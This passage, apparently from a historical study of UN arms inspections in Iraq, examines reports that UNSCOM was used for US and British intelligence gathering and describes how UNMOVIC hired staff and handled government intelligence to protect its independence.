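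But in public, Annan said he had no evidence against UNSCOM, only rumours, according to *Iraq: U.S., UN Deny New Spying Charges* (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, 1999). His spokesman added that Annan knew little about UNSCOM's daily work. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) quoted a source close to Annan's staff who thought both Annan and the Americans were being evasive. The anonymous claims about Annan's evidence contradict his official denial, and neither establishes what the Americans did with the intercepts.

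The US government changed its account within two days. On 6 January the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, denied that the United States had worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko noted that his wording did not rule out collecting information for another purpose and then finding it useful against the regime. By 8 January, US officials had confirmed to the Post that the United States had monitored the radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's security forces on and off for nearly three years. They said they had given UNSCOM everything relevant to its work and kept the rest, which they called a bonus. They blamed Iraq for using the same units to guard its president and its weapons.

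Butler told reporters, "We have never conducted spying for anybody." That is hard to reconcile with his having received the intercepts, unless by "spying" he meant collecting information for reasons other than disarmament. His statement to Gellman that he had never approved help that would serve a government's "unilateral purposes" suggests that he did. UN sources told Gellman that Butler had also assured Annan's aides that he knew of no eavesdropping under cover of inspections. If he did say that, the officials who described the operation two days later contradicted him. But these sources were close to people who wanted Butler to go.

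Whether Shake the Tree stayed within the mandate depends partly on what the information was for. Ekéus argued that the Council's resolutions gave UNSCOM the right to use sensors, and that a radio receiver was a kind of sensor. Duelfer compared the scanners with the U-2, asking why UNSCOM could photograph Iraqi convoys as they moved to avoid inspectors but not record their radio messages. Both arguments support UNSCOM's own use of the intercepts. They do less to justify a system in which another government decided what to collect, kept everything and told UNSCOM what it thought UNSCOM needed to know. Ekéus said he had warned Council members early in 1997, a year before the Americans took over, that hunting for weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam Hussein.

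### Antennas in the camera relays

The most serious allegation concerned the remote monitoring system of cameras at Iraqi industrial sites. When UNSCOM began to install the cameras in 1993, each site recorded its pictures on magnetic tape, along with logs of its electricity use, and inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio instead. Duelfer recalled that a cable could carry the picture only about 150 feet before it degraded, so a site needed a transmitter close to its cameras. The radio signal also weakened with distance, so UNSCOM set up repeater stations along the routes to the capital to strengthen the signal and send it on.

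Inspectors could then watch distant factories almost live on screens in the Baghdad monitoring centre. The Arms Control Association's *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq* reports that about 150 cameras sent pictures this way. According to the Post, the whole system covered more than 300 sites.

Iraq's army used microwave radio links between towers. Each dish sent a narrow beam to the next tower, often from hilltop to hilltop, so little of the signal reached aircraft or satellites overhead. Intercepting it reliably required a receiver on the ground, close to the beam's path. American intelligence agencies could not easily put receivers inside Iraq, but UNSCOM was installing radio equipment across the country with Iraq's permission.

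On 2 March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American agencies had used UNSCOM's remote camera system to spy on Iraq's military communications. He cited unnamed US government employees and documents that described the classified operation. He wrote that the technicians who installed and maintained the system's repeater stations were intelligence operatives, lent to UNSCOM because it could not supply its own specialists. They had hidden antennas for intercepting microwave signals inside the stations and placed some of the stations near important points in Iraq's military network. According to Gellman, the chief designer worked for US military intelligence and made repeated "maintenance" visits to Iraq with his team between September 1995 and June 1996. At least two other technicians who ran the camera system belonged to the CIA's clandestine service.

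The intercepts contained ordinary messages between Iraqi commanders and their infantry and armoured units. These were valuable to American military planners but almost useless to UNSCOM, which, as one inspector put it, had no interest in "the troop rotation policy" of an Iraqi army corps. One US official argued that any piece of information might help make sense of another. Even so, Gellman found nobody who claimed that UNSCOM had authorised the operation or benefited from it.

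A US official told Gellman that Washington had not relied on Shake the Tree alone because it wanted its own access to Iraqi military communications and did not want to depend on an international body that might stop operating. It decided not to tell Ekéus or Butler about this for the same reason. Officials said they had considered the risk of discrediting an international arms control system, but had judged discovery unlikely and the stakes in Iraq high enough to justify the risk.

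Sources in Washington said the CIA had told one person at the top of UNSCOM, Duelfer, so that headquarters staff would not interfere. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. Other Americans at UNSCOM apparently did not know. Its director of operations, US Air Force colonel James Moore, clashed repeatedly with the chief designer, who would tell UNSCOM very little about his work. Washington eventually recalled Moore.

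UNSCOM technicians reportedly detected short bursts of radio transmission from the ground that coincided with U-2 flights, but could not find their source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and reported to Tehran that the Americans might be running a signals intelligence operation from the UN's headquarters there. Britain intercepted his message, and in May 1997 its signals intelligence agency asked the NSA for an explanation, but the NSA did not give one, according to Gellman's sources. These details also come from anonymous sources, so they do not independently support the story.

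Ekéus did not believe that technicians had hidden American antennas in the relay stations. He told Gellman that the stations stood in the open under Iraqi control and that Iraqi counterintelligence agents "were dismantling these stations all the time", so they would have found any part that did not belong. The objection is serious but not decisive. Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying for years and would have had every reason to display a hidden antenna if it found one. But a repeater station normally contains antennas, so an extra one built into its structure would be harder to spot than in most other equipment. Ekéus was also judging what Iraq should have discovered, and he had no direct knowledge of what the technicians had built.

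Butler declined to be interviewed, and his spokesman said he had no knowledge of the matter. According to close associates, Butler said privately that if the story was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers". CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that Annan also denied any direct knowledge and regretted that some people on UN business had not kept to disarmament.

Washington was much more guarded in March than it had been in January. A week earlier, a State Department spokesman had dismissed the charges of espionage inside UNSCOM as fit only for Saddam Hussein's propaganda. Now spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat any categorical denial. Rubin would neither confirm nor deny the report. The White House spokesman, David Leavy, said that everything the United States did had been to support UNSCOM's search for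 hidden weapons. That contradicted Gellman's account of the antennas, but Leavy would not discuss whether Washington had kept UNSCOM in the dark. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* described two ways the antennas differed from the operation that officials had already admitted. UNSCOM had not known about them, and they had collected information unrelated to its mandate.

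It seems more likely than not that the antennas existed, though in these accounts no official confirms them and no named witness describes seeing one. The Post's account contains many specific details, which counts in its favour. The governments' silence also gives the story some support, because Washington had denied parts of a report it considered wrong in January. That silence does not prove the story, since intelligence agencies often refuse to comment on true and false reports alike.

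Ekéus and Duelfer both discussed spying again in their 2000 interviews. Ekéus was less certain than he had been a year earlier. He mentioned reports that one individual had broken his trust and tried to organise an undercover operation, but said, "I don't know if it is true or not." If they were true, he thought the operation was "stupid beyond belief", because it had harmed UNSCOM and made it easier for Russia and others to attack the commission. He seemed to place the operation mostly in Butler's time, whereas the Post dated the installation of the antennas to Ekéus's.

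Duelfer did not mention the relay antennas or the CIA's reported warning to him. When the interviewer asked whether governments had placed spies in UNSCOM, he replied that UNSCOM asked for people with certain skills and the lending governments decided whom to send. That may well be true, but it is consistent with the Post's account, because UNSCOM could have asked for radio engineers in good faith and received intelligence officers who were also radio engineers.

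### British and American intelligence officers on the teams

It was no secret that some inspectors came from intelligence services. Duelfer said UNSCOM understood that many of its experts came from national security establishments. US and UN officials told the Post in January 1999 that intelligence agents from several countries had served on inspection teams, though the US officials insisted that none of their people had reported to Washington outside UNSCOM's channels. According to TIME, Russia sent a senior officer of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, who had previously served in New York.

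In the British newspaper the Independent, *MI6 officers worked in Iraq as UN inspectors* (Lashmar and Usborne, 1999) reported that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had placed officers in UNSCOM soon after its creation in 1991. Sources in the British government and at the UN said that one officer had joined for a period and that others were thought to have rotated through the teams. The article also reported that these officers had collected intelligence independently, which would have breached their duty to UNSCOM. The Foreign Office said it did not comment on intelligence matters, and both it and UNSCOM refused to provide a list of British inspectors. The story relies on unnamed sources in a single newspaper, with no supporting document or named witness.

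Ritter made similar claims about the CIA on the record. He had resigned in August 1998, accusing Washington of cutting off intelligence that UNSCOM needed. In February 1999 the New York Times described the proofs of his forthcoming book. According to a CBS News summary, he wrote that he and a senior CIA official had organised some of the most complicated inspections and that the agency had placed paramilitary officers on the teams. He also wrote that nine CIA officials were with a team in Iraq during an attempted coup against Saddam Hussein in June 1996, and that they might have organised the coup attempt. Arms Control Today reported his claim that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992.

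Ritter had been close to the secret work and helped create Shake the Tree, so he was in a position to know about CIA involvement in inspections. He also had a grievance against Washington, which was trying to discredit him. The New York Times noted that he did not provide proof of everything he said. The coup claim has the least proof, although it needs the most. In his interview, Duelfer confirmed that inspectors were in a standoff at security sites in Baghdad around that time, but not that any of them took part in a coup.

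The evidence for each of these channels is of very different quality, as the table shows.

| Channel | Dates | Who ran it | UNSCOM leaders who knew | Who received the information | Within the mandate? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors reporting home | From 1991 | Inspectors and their governments | Ekéus and Duelfer knew of cases | Home governments | Not without the chairman's permission | Ekéus and Duelfer on record; unnamed US official |
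| U-2 and satellite photographs | 1991–98 | United States | All | UNSCOM and the United States; Israel unconfirmed | Yes, with a by-product for Washington | Official admission; named witnesses |
| Shake the Tree, portable scanners | 1996–97 | UNSCOM, with Israeli, British and US help | Ekéus, Butler, Duelfer | Britain, Israel and the United States; UNSCOM late or not at all | Yes, by UNSCOM's reading | Ekéus's 1996 memo; official admission |
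| Shake the Tree, automatic devices | March–December 1998 | United States | Butler, Duelfer | NSA, which passed on a selection | Partly | Official admission; unnamed officials on details |
| Antennas in camera relays | From 1996 until some time before December 1998 | US military intelligence and CIA | Neither chairman; reportedly Duelfer | United States | No | Unnamed officials and documents cited by Gellman; no official confirmation or denial |
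| MI6 officers on teams | From 1991 | Britain | Unknown | Britain | No, if they reported separately | Unnamed sources cited by Lashmar and Usborne |
| CIA officers on teams | From 1992, by Ritter's account | CIA | Unclear | Unclear | Disputed | Ritter, without proof of every claim; officials admit only that agents served |

### Did the information help choose the targets in December 1998?

The most damaging accusation was that inspectors had helped the United States and Britain choose bombing targets for Operation Desert Fox. Ekéus recalled that a Russian newspaper had made a similar allegation in 1995 or 1996, claiming that UNSCOM was advising the Americans on targets. He protested to Moscow and obtained a retraction. The reports of January 1999 revived the charge and linked it to Shake the Tree. According to Arms Control Today, the Post and Globe reports claimed that information about Saddam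 Hussein's security services had helped Washington target the regime in December.

American officials conceded part of this, telling TIME that the automatic devices had recorded information that could help track the security forces and provide details of possible bombing targets. But one senior intelligence official said the material had "helped us only moderately", because the United States already had many other sources on Iraq. Officials told the Post that the intercepts Washington kept had been of little value against the Iraqi government. These officials had an interest in playing down the material, but they did not deny that it existed or that planners could have used it.

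Washington's public denials did not rule out the charge. Leavy said that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used for "regime-change activities", but a planner could use an intercept to choose a bombing target without considering the bombing an attempt to change the regime. The denial also did not cover intelligence collected for other purposes, and Gellman described the antennas in the relays as serving such purposes. He reported that American military planners valued the messages those antennas picked up, but he did not connect the messages to the December strikes, and the operation had ended before then.

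Washington could also have learned about targets through UNSCOM in ways other than radio intercepts. Inspectors had been inside bases of the Special Republican Guard and the security services, and American members of the teams were debriefed when they came home. The U-2 had photographed Iraq for seven years. Duelfer, speaking of American bombing in general, said planners chose buildings largely from overhead pictures. If UNSCOM's work did help the planners, the photographs and the inspectors' knowledge may have mattered more than the eavesdropping that caused the scandal.

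Some knowledge gained through UNSCOM therefore probably reached the people who planned the strikes, since the United States already had so much of it. It is much less certain that the intercepts guided the choice of targets, because none of these reports matched a particular target to a particular recording.

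## How UNMOVIC hired, trained and shielded its staff

The Amorim panel reported at the end of March 1999, a few weeks after the Washington Post's article about antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays. Its members had in mind a "renovated UNSCOM" rather than a new commission, and acknowledged that they had not considered the staffing implications at length. But a few paragraphs of their report contained most of the rules Blix later adopted for hiring staff and handling intelligence.

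### The Amorim panel and Resolution 1284

In its report to the UN Security Council, the panel recommended that everyone working for the commission have the status of an international civil servant under Article 100. It said the commission should limit its use of cost-free experts, in line with general UN policy, and employ more people directly "wherever operationally possible". A roster of outside specialists could supply temporary inspectors to work alongside permanent staff. The panel also wanted every employee to sign an enforceable service agreement. It favoured inspectors from many countries, but put competence and impartiality first.

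The panel gave this advice without mentioning the spying reports, but Springer saw a link between those reports and the preference for UN employees. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, thought the panel's advice on intelligence also alluded to them. It also thought the panel hoped to win over both camps in the Council, because intrusive inspections would appeal to the United States and Britain, and a break with UNSCOM would appeal to China, France and Russia.

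In Resolution 1284, the Security Council adopted most of the panel's staffing advice. Paragraph 6 gave the new chairman 45 days from his appointment to submit an organisational plan. He had to recruit "suitably qualified and experienced personnel" from the widest possible range of countries and give them technical and cultural training. Under the resolution, they "would be regarded as international civil servants subject to Article 100", but it did not specify who would pay them. UNSCOM's inspectors had held much the same status during a mission while their governments paid them. The Council told the chairman to follow the panel's recommendations "as appropriate", which left Blix to propose how far UNMOVIC would rely on cost-free experts.

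### Blix's hiring rules

In UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000), which Annan sent to the Council on 6 April, Blix said that the UN would pay the staff on its normal terms of employment. Most would be UN employees, bound by Article 100 of the UN Charter and by strict rules of confidentiality. Blix said this would help give the commission the "clear United Nations identity" that the panel had asked for.

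He could make this promise because UNMOVIC had money. In *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification*, a lecture to trainee inspectors in Paris, Blix (2000) explained that only a limited number of states had contributed to UNSCOM, so people came to see its staff as unrepresentative of the UN as a whole. UNMOVIC took over UNSCOM's share of Iraq's oil revenue and, unlike UNSCOM, had this income from the start, so it could offer contracts to experts from any country.

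The plan allowed cost-free experts only "in special circumstances" and with the chairman's express approval. Blix did not define special circumstances, so the limit depended on his judgement and that of any successor, but the chairman now had to approve each exception.

By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left. Those who remained on government contracts had to compete with other applicants for the new UN posts at UNMOVIC. Blix wanted to hire some of them because inspections had stopped sixteen months earlier and new staff needed to learn from people who knew the Iraqi programmes. Buchanan moved to UNMOVIC and was its spokesman by August 2000. The Arms Control Association's *UNMOVIC Releases Modified Readiness Report* states that by then all of the commission's staff were UN employees and none were on loan.

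Blix's plan did not include a deputy chairman, a post that Americans had held throughout UNSCOM's existence. Instead, he would name a senior official to act for him when he was away. The plan therefore created no second-in-command post that a particular government could come to regard as its own, though Blix did have a deputy, Perricos, by the time he left in 2003. The United States could still expect a senior position. According to RFE/RL's *Iraq Report* (2000), which cited the New York Times, an American would probably take charge of training and equipping the inspectors.

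Governments also had a voice through the College of Commissioners, the advisory board. Its members served as individual experts, but UNMOVIC's staff noticed that some expressed national views. The staff thought this was useful because it gave the Council's permanent members somewhere other than the Council itself to comment on inspections.

The plan called for staff from "the broadest possible geographical base", and Blix applied this to both inspection teams and headquarters. He also had to follow Article 101 of the UN Charter, which makes efficiency, competence and integrity the main criteria for hiring UN staff. These aims could conflict, since only a few states had people with experience of producing chemical or biological weapons. UNMOVIC's staff later argued that inspectors from other countries brought different skills and viewpoints, which could temper a team's judgements. A wide mix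 also made it harder for Iraq to accuse every team of working for its enemies.

Blix also changed the chain of command. UNSCOM's chief inspectors had reported directly to the chairman. UNMOVIC appointed only headquarters staff as chief inspectors, and they reported to the director of planning and operations, who also chose each team's members. A longer-term employee of the commission therefore led each team, even when most of its members came from the roster. A separate division, which UNSCOM had lacked, analysed what the teams found.

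### The roster and its training courses

UNMOVIC could not sensibly hire a full inspectorate in 2000 because Iraq refused to let inspectors in. Blix proposed to fill the essential headquarters posts first and recruit the rest when inspections were about to begin. Meanwhile, the roster let him prepare many more people without employing them.

Governments helped UNMOVIC find inspectors, as they had for UNSCOM. UNMOVIC asked them to identify suitable candidates, and wrote to them again in November 2000 to make sure it had enough people for its third training course. But it put candidates on its roster only after they had completed its training, which usually took about a month. When it needed someone, it offered that person a short-term contract as a UN staff member. The training requirement was stricter than the panel had advised, because the panel had assumed that people on short appointments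 would learn on the job, as most of UNSCOM's inspectors had done.

UNMOVIC held its first training course in New York in the summer of 2000. Al Bawaba's *UN Building up Arms Inspection Team for Iraq* (2000) quoted Buchanan as saying that the 44 trainees came from 19 countries, "a wider spread than UNSCOM ever had at any one time". As UNSCOM's former spokesman, he was well placed to make the comparison, though he was also promoting his new employer. About half of the trainees stayed in New York as core staff, and the rest became the first reserve. Buchanan estimated that UNMOVIC would need slightly more than 130 people at full strength. UNMOVIC (2000) told the Council that with this first group it could already plan and begin some of the preparatory work in Iraq.

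France hosted the second course, in November and December 2000, for 58 people of about 23 nationalities. They learned about the commission's legal rights and Iraq's obligations, the history of Iraq's weapons programmes, and the type of weapon each would work on. They also studied Iraq's history, religion and culture, as Resolution 1284 required. The French government supplied staff for health and safety training and arranged visits to relevant sites, and the lecturers were unpaid. Blix's plan had also called for lessons in handling confrontations. The trainees got to know one another well before they went to Iraq.

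UNMOVIC also ran more specialised courses. About 20 people attended an advanced course on biological weapons in November 2001, and China hosted a course in Beijing for 15 chemical experts in September 2002. Potential chief inspectors attended sessions in New York in autumn 2001, in addition to the general training. The sixth basic course, held in Vienna in October 2002, had 54 participants, who also trained in Germany and Sweden.

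All UNMOVIC staff worked from the same procedures. In UNSCOM's early years, chief inspectors often used whatever rules on safety, sampling and secure communications they knew from their previous jobs. In the two years before its inspections began, UNMOVIC wrote a handbook covering these matters, as well as inspectors' rights and their dealings with the press.

UNMOVIC's quarterly reports to the Council record its growth. The figures below come from the *Third quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000), the *Seventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001) and the *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002).

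| End of November | Core staff in New York | Nationalities of core staff | Women in core staff | People on the roster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43 | 20 | 10 | 23 |
| 2001 | 46 | 24 | 9 | 180 |
| 2002 | 73 | 29 | 10 | 267 |

The roster grew more than tenfold in two years, while the core staff grew by 70 per cent. In November 2001 the people on the roster came from 36 countries, and UNMOVIC later reported more than 50. The number of women at headquarters did not rise, although Blix's plan had made gender balance a consideration in hiring. The number of women mattered in the field because inspectors sometimes had to search private homes and parts of sites that Iraq had set aside for women.

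Buchanan's comparison and the growing list of nationalities suggest that UNMOVIC drew on more countries than UNSCOM had. The reports do not give staff numbers for each country, so they do not show how many of the staff were American or whether one country still supplied far more people than any other.

The roster also meant that many inspectors were international civil servants only from when UNMOVIC called them up until their contracts ended. A specialist who returned to a government laboratory after a mission would again be working for that government. The core staff, on fixed-term contracts, worked for the commission for longer periods.

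When inspections resumed, UNMOVIC first sent eleven headquarters experts in biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles, who reached Iraq on 25 November 2002. Groups from the roster followed, and the commission expected to have about 100 inspectors there by the end of December, plus support staff.

### The one-way rule

UNSCOM's chief inspectors had dealt directly with governments, over satellite pictures and at the Gateway office in Bahrain. Blix's plan ended this practice. Governments could give intelligence only to the chairman or to a new Office for Outside Information, whose head examined it critically and judged whether inspectors could use it. That official worked in the Division of Information but could not routinely share sensitive material with its director. Only the chairman, and staff he named because they needed it for their work, could see such material.

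Under the one-way rule, governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence, but it would give them none in return. The Amorim panel, which had proposed the rule, recognised that the commission would still have to talk to the governments that supplied information. Blix's plan allowed UNMOVIC to ask governments for clarification and to tell them what kinds of information would be useful.

This allowance made the rule workable but less absolute. UNMOVIC could withhold its findings, but if it asked for more detail about a particular factory, the government would learn that the inspectors were interested in that factory. UNSCOM's requests for U-2 photographs had given Washington the same kind of clue.

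Blix told the trainees in Paris that UNMOVIC would not eavesdrop electronically, "whether or not such activity would fall within what Security Council resolutions authorize". He thus left open whether UNSCOM had been entitled to intercept Iraqi radio traffic. He also told the trainees not to seek information about Iraq's conventional forces unless it bore on banned weapons, and to keep confidential any they came across by accident. The antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays had reportedly collected such information.

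The rule gave governments a reason to withhold intelligence, because a government that hands over a secret usually wants to know whether it was accurate, and intelligence services tend to trade information rather than give it away. UNMOVIC's staff acknowledged in their history that the rule may have discouraged some governments, but thought it had strengthened the commission's independence. The panel had advised that governments would share more as they grew more confident in the commission's handling of secrets. Direct hiring was supposed to help, since UNSCOM had found it harder to assure a government that its secrets were safe when many of the people in the office worked for other governments.

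UNMOVIC also restricted information within its own offices. Blix's plan limited details of inspection sites and timing, and access to the central database, to people who needed them. But neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC kept a fully reliable register of incoming material, and their staff acknowledged that some documents had been lost, misplaced or stolen.

### Buying what UNSCOM had borrowed

UNMOVIC also needed information of its own. It had inherited more than a million documents from UNSCOM, but according to a United Nations report of August 2001, they mostly covered the years before December 1998. To find out what had changed since then, UNMOVIC bought images from a commercial satellite company. Its analysts compared them with some 15,000 older images to look for new construction, and drew site plans for inspectors.

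UNSCOM could hardly have bought its own satellite images in 1991, because commercial pictures were not yet sharp enough or delivered quickly enough. By 2003 they could show details about 60 centimetres across. UNMOVIC could keep and study these pictures, unlike the secret American ones. But in November 2001 it told the Council that pictures from governments had been "very valuable" and that it hoped for more. The images it bought let it check what governments provided, though they did not replace it.

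UNMOVIC also paid outside researchers to search published material. The Monterey Institute of International Studies, an American university centre, collected unclassified data for it, and a French research institute reviewed sources from Europe, the Mediterranean and the Middle East. These studies helped UNMOVIC see which facilities Iraq had rebuilt.

The commission also bought or hired most of its equipment, so inspectors could practise in advance on the instruments they would use in Iraq. It set up its own laboratory in Baghdad to screen samples and arranged for a network of laboratories abroad to analyse them further. It chartered helicopters and equipped one to take pictures by day and night. UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002), a page for the public, emphasised the new commission's oil funding and its staff's status as UN employees.

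The table compares how the two commissions worked in principle.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly on secondment, with governments paying | UN employees on fixed-term contracts; roster members on short-term UN contracts |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors; others learned on the job | About a month for everyone before deployment, with further courses for some |
| Intelligence | Came through several channels; some information went back to governments | Came only through the chairman or one office; UNMOVIC gave none in return |
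| Equipment | Mostly lent by governments until 1996 | Mostly bought or hired with oil money |
| Command | Chief inspectors, often from outside headquarters, reported to the chairman | Chief inspectors, all from headquarters, reported to the director of planning and operations |

### What governments still lent

UNMOVIC still borrowed a few specialists, mainly medical and communications staff, who worked in Iraq at their governments' expense. New Zealand had supplied the operators for UNSCOM's communications centre in Baghdad, and UNMOVIC continued the arrangement. Governments also lent special equipment, such as ground-penetrating radar, and provided much of the training free of charge.

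The most important loans were aircraft. The United States again provided the U-2 and France provided medium-altitude Mirage jets, both at no cost to the UN. The commission was also testing unmanned German aircraft that could send live pictures. These flights were hard to reconcile with the one-way rule, since the government that operates a reconnaissance plane is likely to see what it photographs, as Washington had when the U-2 flew for UNSCOM. Blix could use contracts to prevent his staff from passing information to a government, but those contracts did not cover lent aircraft and their crews.

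The commission also depended on an unnamed member state, which had helped to provide the system that encrypted some messages between Baghdad and New York. The system was more advanced than most commercial products of the time, but UNMOVIC's staff recognised that some countries could break it with considerable expertise and expense. They considered it essential to stop Iraq from reading the messages, and less important to keep out the countries with the best codebreakers. A system built specially for the UN would have been expensive and might have been no safer. The commissions sent their most sensitive material by messenger.

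## The case that borrowed staff compromised UNSCOM

Critics of secondment argued that experts on loan have two employers, the commission and the government that pays them, and that the country under inspection cannot tell which one they are serving. This argument did not depend on most of UNSCOM's inspectors being spies. The uncertainty alone gives the inspected country a reason to keep them out, or at least an excuse that other governments will believe. Security Council members that already dislike the inspections find it easier to stop supporting them. States that have accepted inspectors under other arms treaties may begin to distrust those inspectors too.

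Iraqi officials argued from 1991 that borrowed staff compromised UNSCOM, and Russia took up parts of the argument on the Security Council. Annan's advisers made the same case when the spying reports appeared in January 1999. Susan Wright, a writer on biological weapons, also made it in "The Hijacking of UNSCOM", an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

### Two employers

Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, wrote that UNSCOM had no means of checking the experts governments sent. It also had no special reason to do so, because its job was to find out what Iraq was hiding. Intelligence experience could be useful. Kay told the Los Angeles Times in 1992 that a team needing someone to photograph documents would want a person who had done it before. He was not surprised that Saddam Hussein failed to see the fine line between spying and inspecting.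 The UN lost an experienced team leader when Kay left the inspections, partly because Iraq's claims that he worked for the CIA had made it impossible for him to return to Baghdad.

Other countries that lent staff also had interests of their own. Commission officials told Crossette that someone, apparently Russians, had warned Iraq of early inspections until UNSCOM found the leaks and changed its procedures. In 1998 Russia and France added "political advisers" to the headquarters staff, and colleagues from other countries believed they were there to monitor and influence the work. *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999), published in the Village Voice, claimed without giving evidence that both countries had used inspectors as spies because they wanted to do business with Iraq. The leaks alone suggest that loyalty to a home government could help Iraq as well as harm it.

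Tariq Aziz set out Iraq's case most fully in an October 1997 letter that Iraq's ambassador sent to the Council (Hamdoon 1997, *Letter dated 29 October 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*). Aziz wrote that Washington had declared its intention to change Iraq's government and to keep the embargo whatever Iraq did. He argued that UNSCOM was "no longer a neutral institution" because Americans and others who carried out American policy held senior posts in it. Any one of them, he claimed, could invent a crisis, which the United States would then use to push a new resolution through the Council. His argument rested on the open hostility of the inspectors' employer to Iraq, so he did not need to prove a particular act of spying.

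Iraq also could do little to check its suspicions. *The US Interest-Directed Spying Activities of the Special Commission*, which presents Iraq's side of the dispute, says that UNSCOM's immunities let its staff bring in sealed cases of equipment that Iraqi officials could not open.

Wright described the resulting dilemma in a statement that the Institute for Public Accuracy published when UNMOVIC's inspectors reached Baghdad in 2002. Admitting inspectors who were spying would expose Iraq's defences, but Washington could treat resistance as grounds for war. She wanted the boundary between the inspectors' mandate and the interests of individual states kept "pristinely clear". She also noted that, by Blix's count, 30 of UNMOVIC's inspectors were American, more than from any other country. The UN now paid the inspectors under its own contracts, but the number of Americans was still a ground for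 suspicion.

One of Annan's advisers objected on principle, telling Gellman that the UN "cannot be party to an operation to overthrow one of its member states". UNMOVIC drew a more practical lesson in its history. It wrote that close help from a few governments had created a strong perception that UNSCOM was under American and, perhaps to a lesser degree, British influence. It concluded that an inspection agency must be independent and "be seen to be totally independent", or the inspected country will fear that inspections serve some other purpose, such as keeping it permanently weak. This conclusion suited UNMOVIC, which the Council had designed with independence in mind, but it has other support, since Duelfer had also admitted that inspectors took information home with them.

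### The Agriculture Ministry, 1992

Iraq first won a concession on inspectors' nationality in July 1992. UNSCOM believed that the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad held archives on Iraq's missile and nuclear programmes. On 5 July Iraq barred the inspectors from the building and claimed that the two American team leaders were CIA agents. The charge had some basis in the previous year's four-day standoff in the car park, when Kay's team reported its findings to the State Department by satellite telephone. The UN later apologised.

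On 19 July Iraq offered to let in experts from "neutral" countries, according to the Associated Press' *Iraq Offers to Let 'Neutral' Arms Experts Into Building* (1992). A week later Ekéus and Iraq's UN ambassador reached an agreement, described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-Iraq Accord Ends Threat of Allied Strike* (1992). Six inspectors from countries outside the Gulf War coalition would enter the ministry and pick out documents, but stay out of the minister's private office. Americans could therefore not enter the building, but two would apparently be in a second group that studied the documents elsewhere.

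The team found nothing directly related to banned weapons. Its German leader, Achim Biermann, said that relevant material might have been removed from the building before the search, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspectors Come Up Empty* (1992). Iraq had had three weeks to remove it, and for part of that time the building was unguarded because harassment had forced the inspectors to stop their round-the-clock watch.

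Ekéus denied that Iraq had won, and President George H. W. Bush said that Saddam Hussein had "caved in". Bush had a point, because Iraq agreed while the United States was threatening air strikes. It is unclear whether changing the team would have been enough without that threat. Still, Iraq had used the inspectors' nationality to win a concession and gain time. If the archives were there, the delay helped Iraq more than the absence of Americans did, which suggests that nationality was at least partly an excuse.

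### The expulsion of the Americans, 1997

Iraq asked for much more in 1997. In his letter, Aziz offered to keep cooperating if no American took part in any UNSCOM activity inside Iraq, and he gave the Americans a week to leave. He asked UNSCOM to replace the U-2 with an Iraqi aircraft or one from a neutral country. He also wanted the other permanent members of the Council to hold leading positions in the commission.

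Butler suspended operations the same day. He told reporters that no member state could decide which UN personnel were acceptable, and asked whether Britain would be next. He described himself as "nationality-blind" and said that Iraq had agreed to accept whatever staff the commission hired (UN 1997). Ekéus had accepted a team without Americans for one building while insisting that they would take part in later missions, but Iraq was now demanding that Butler exclude them permanently.

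Iraq and UNSCOM disagreed about how many of UNSCOM's staff were American. Aziz claimed that Americans made up almost a third of some 180 staff. Butler put their share at 14 per cent, behind Chile's 22 per cent, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Collapse of Iraq-UNSCOM Relations* (1997). Most of the Chileans ran the helicopters. Butler said that only 10 of the 100 staff in Baghdad were American, but he did not know how many Americans were among the roughly 1,000 people UNSCOM used in a year. His figures suggested that Aziz had exaggerated, but they did not settle Aziz's complaint about American influence. The United States supplied fewer people than Chile, but it also supplied the deputy chairman, the satellite pictures and the decoding of intercepted messages.

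Iraq postponed the expulsion while Annan's envoys tried to negotiate. It told UNSCOM that teams due to work between 9 and 12 November could go ahead without their American members. After Iraq ordered out the last six Americans on 13 November, Butler defended his decision to withdraw the others as well, saying that if he had stayed on without the Americans, he would have completed Saddam Hussein's policy for him.

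Some of Iraq's behaviour fits a sincere objection to UNSCOM's American staff. Iraq was willing to work with the other inspectors. It had refused entry to an American from the IAEA, but then told the agency that all its staff were welcome as usual. Iraq was not accusing the IAEA, an older organisation, of serving American policy in the same way.

Other evidence suggests that Iraq's objection to American inspectors was an excuse. During the standoff Iraq interfered with UNSCOM's monitoring equipment, and Butler said it had also obstructed cameras and moved machinery. Duelfer, an American, told reporters that Iraqis on the ground seemed to treat all inspectors alike, so the objection probably came from Baghdad's leaders rather than from friction during inspections. Aziz's letter ended by asking the Council to lift the oil embargo. In August 1998 Iraq stopped inspections by every nationality,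 which an objection to Americans cannot explain.

Iraq probably acted both to end sanctions and out of fear that American inspectors were helping Washington to attack its leaders. That fear was reasonable, since Shake the Tree had been running for nearly two years when Aziz wrote his letter. Iraq was right that the United States was learning about its security forces through the commission, though it could not prove this at the time.

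### Support on the Security Council

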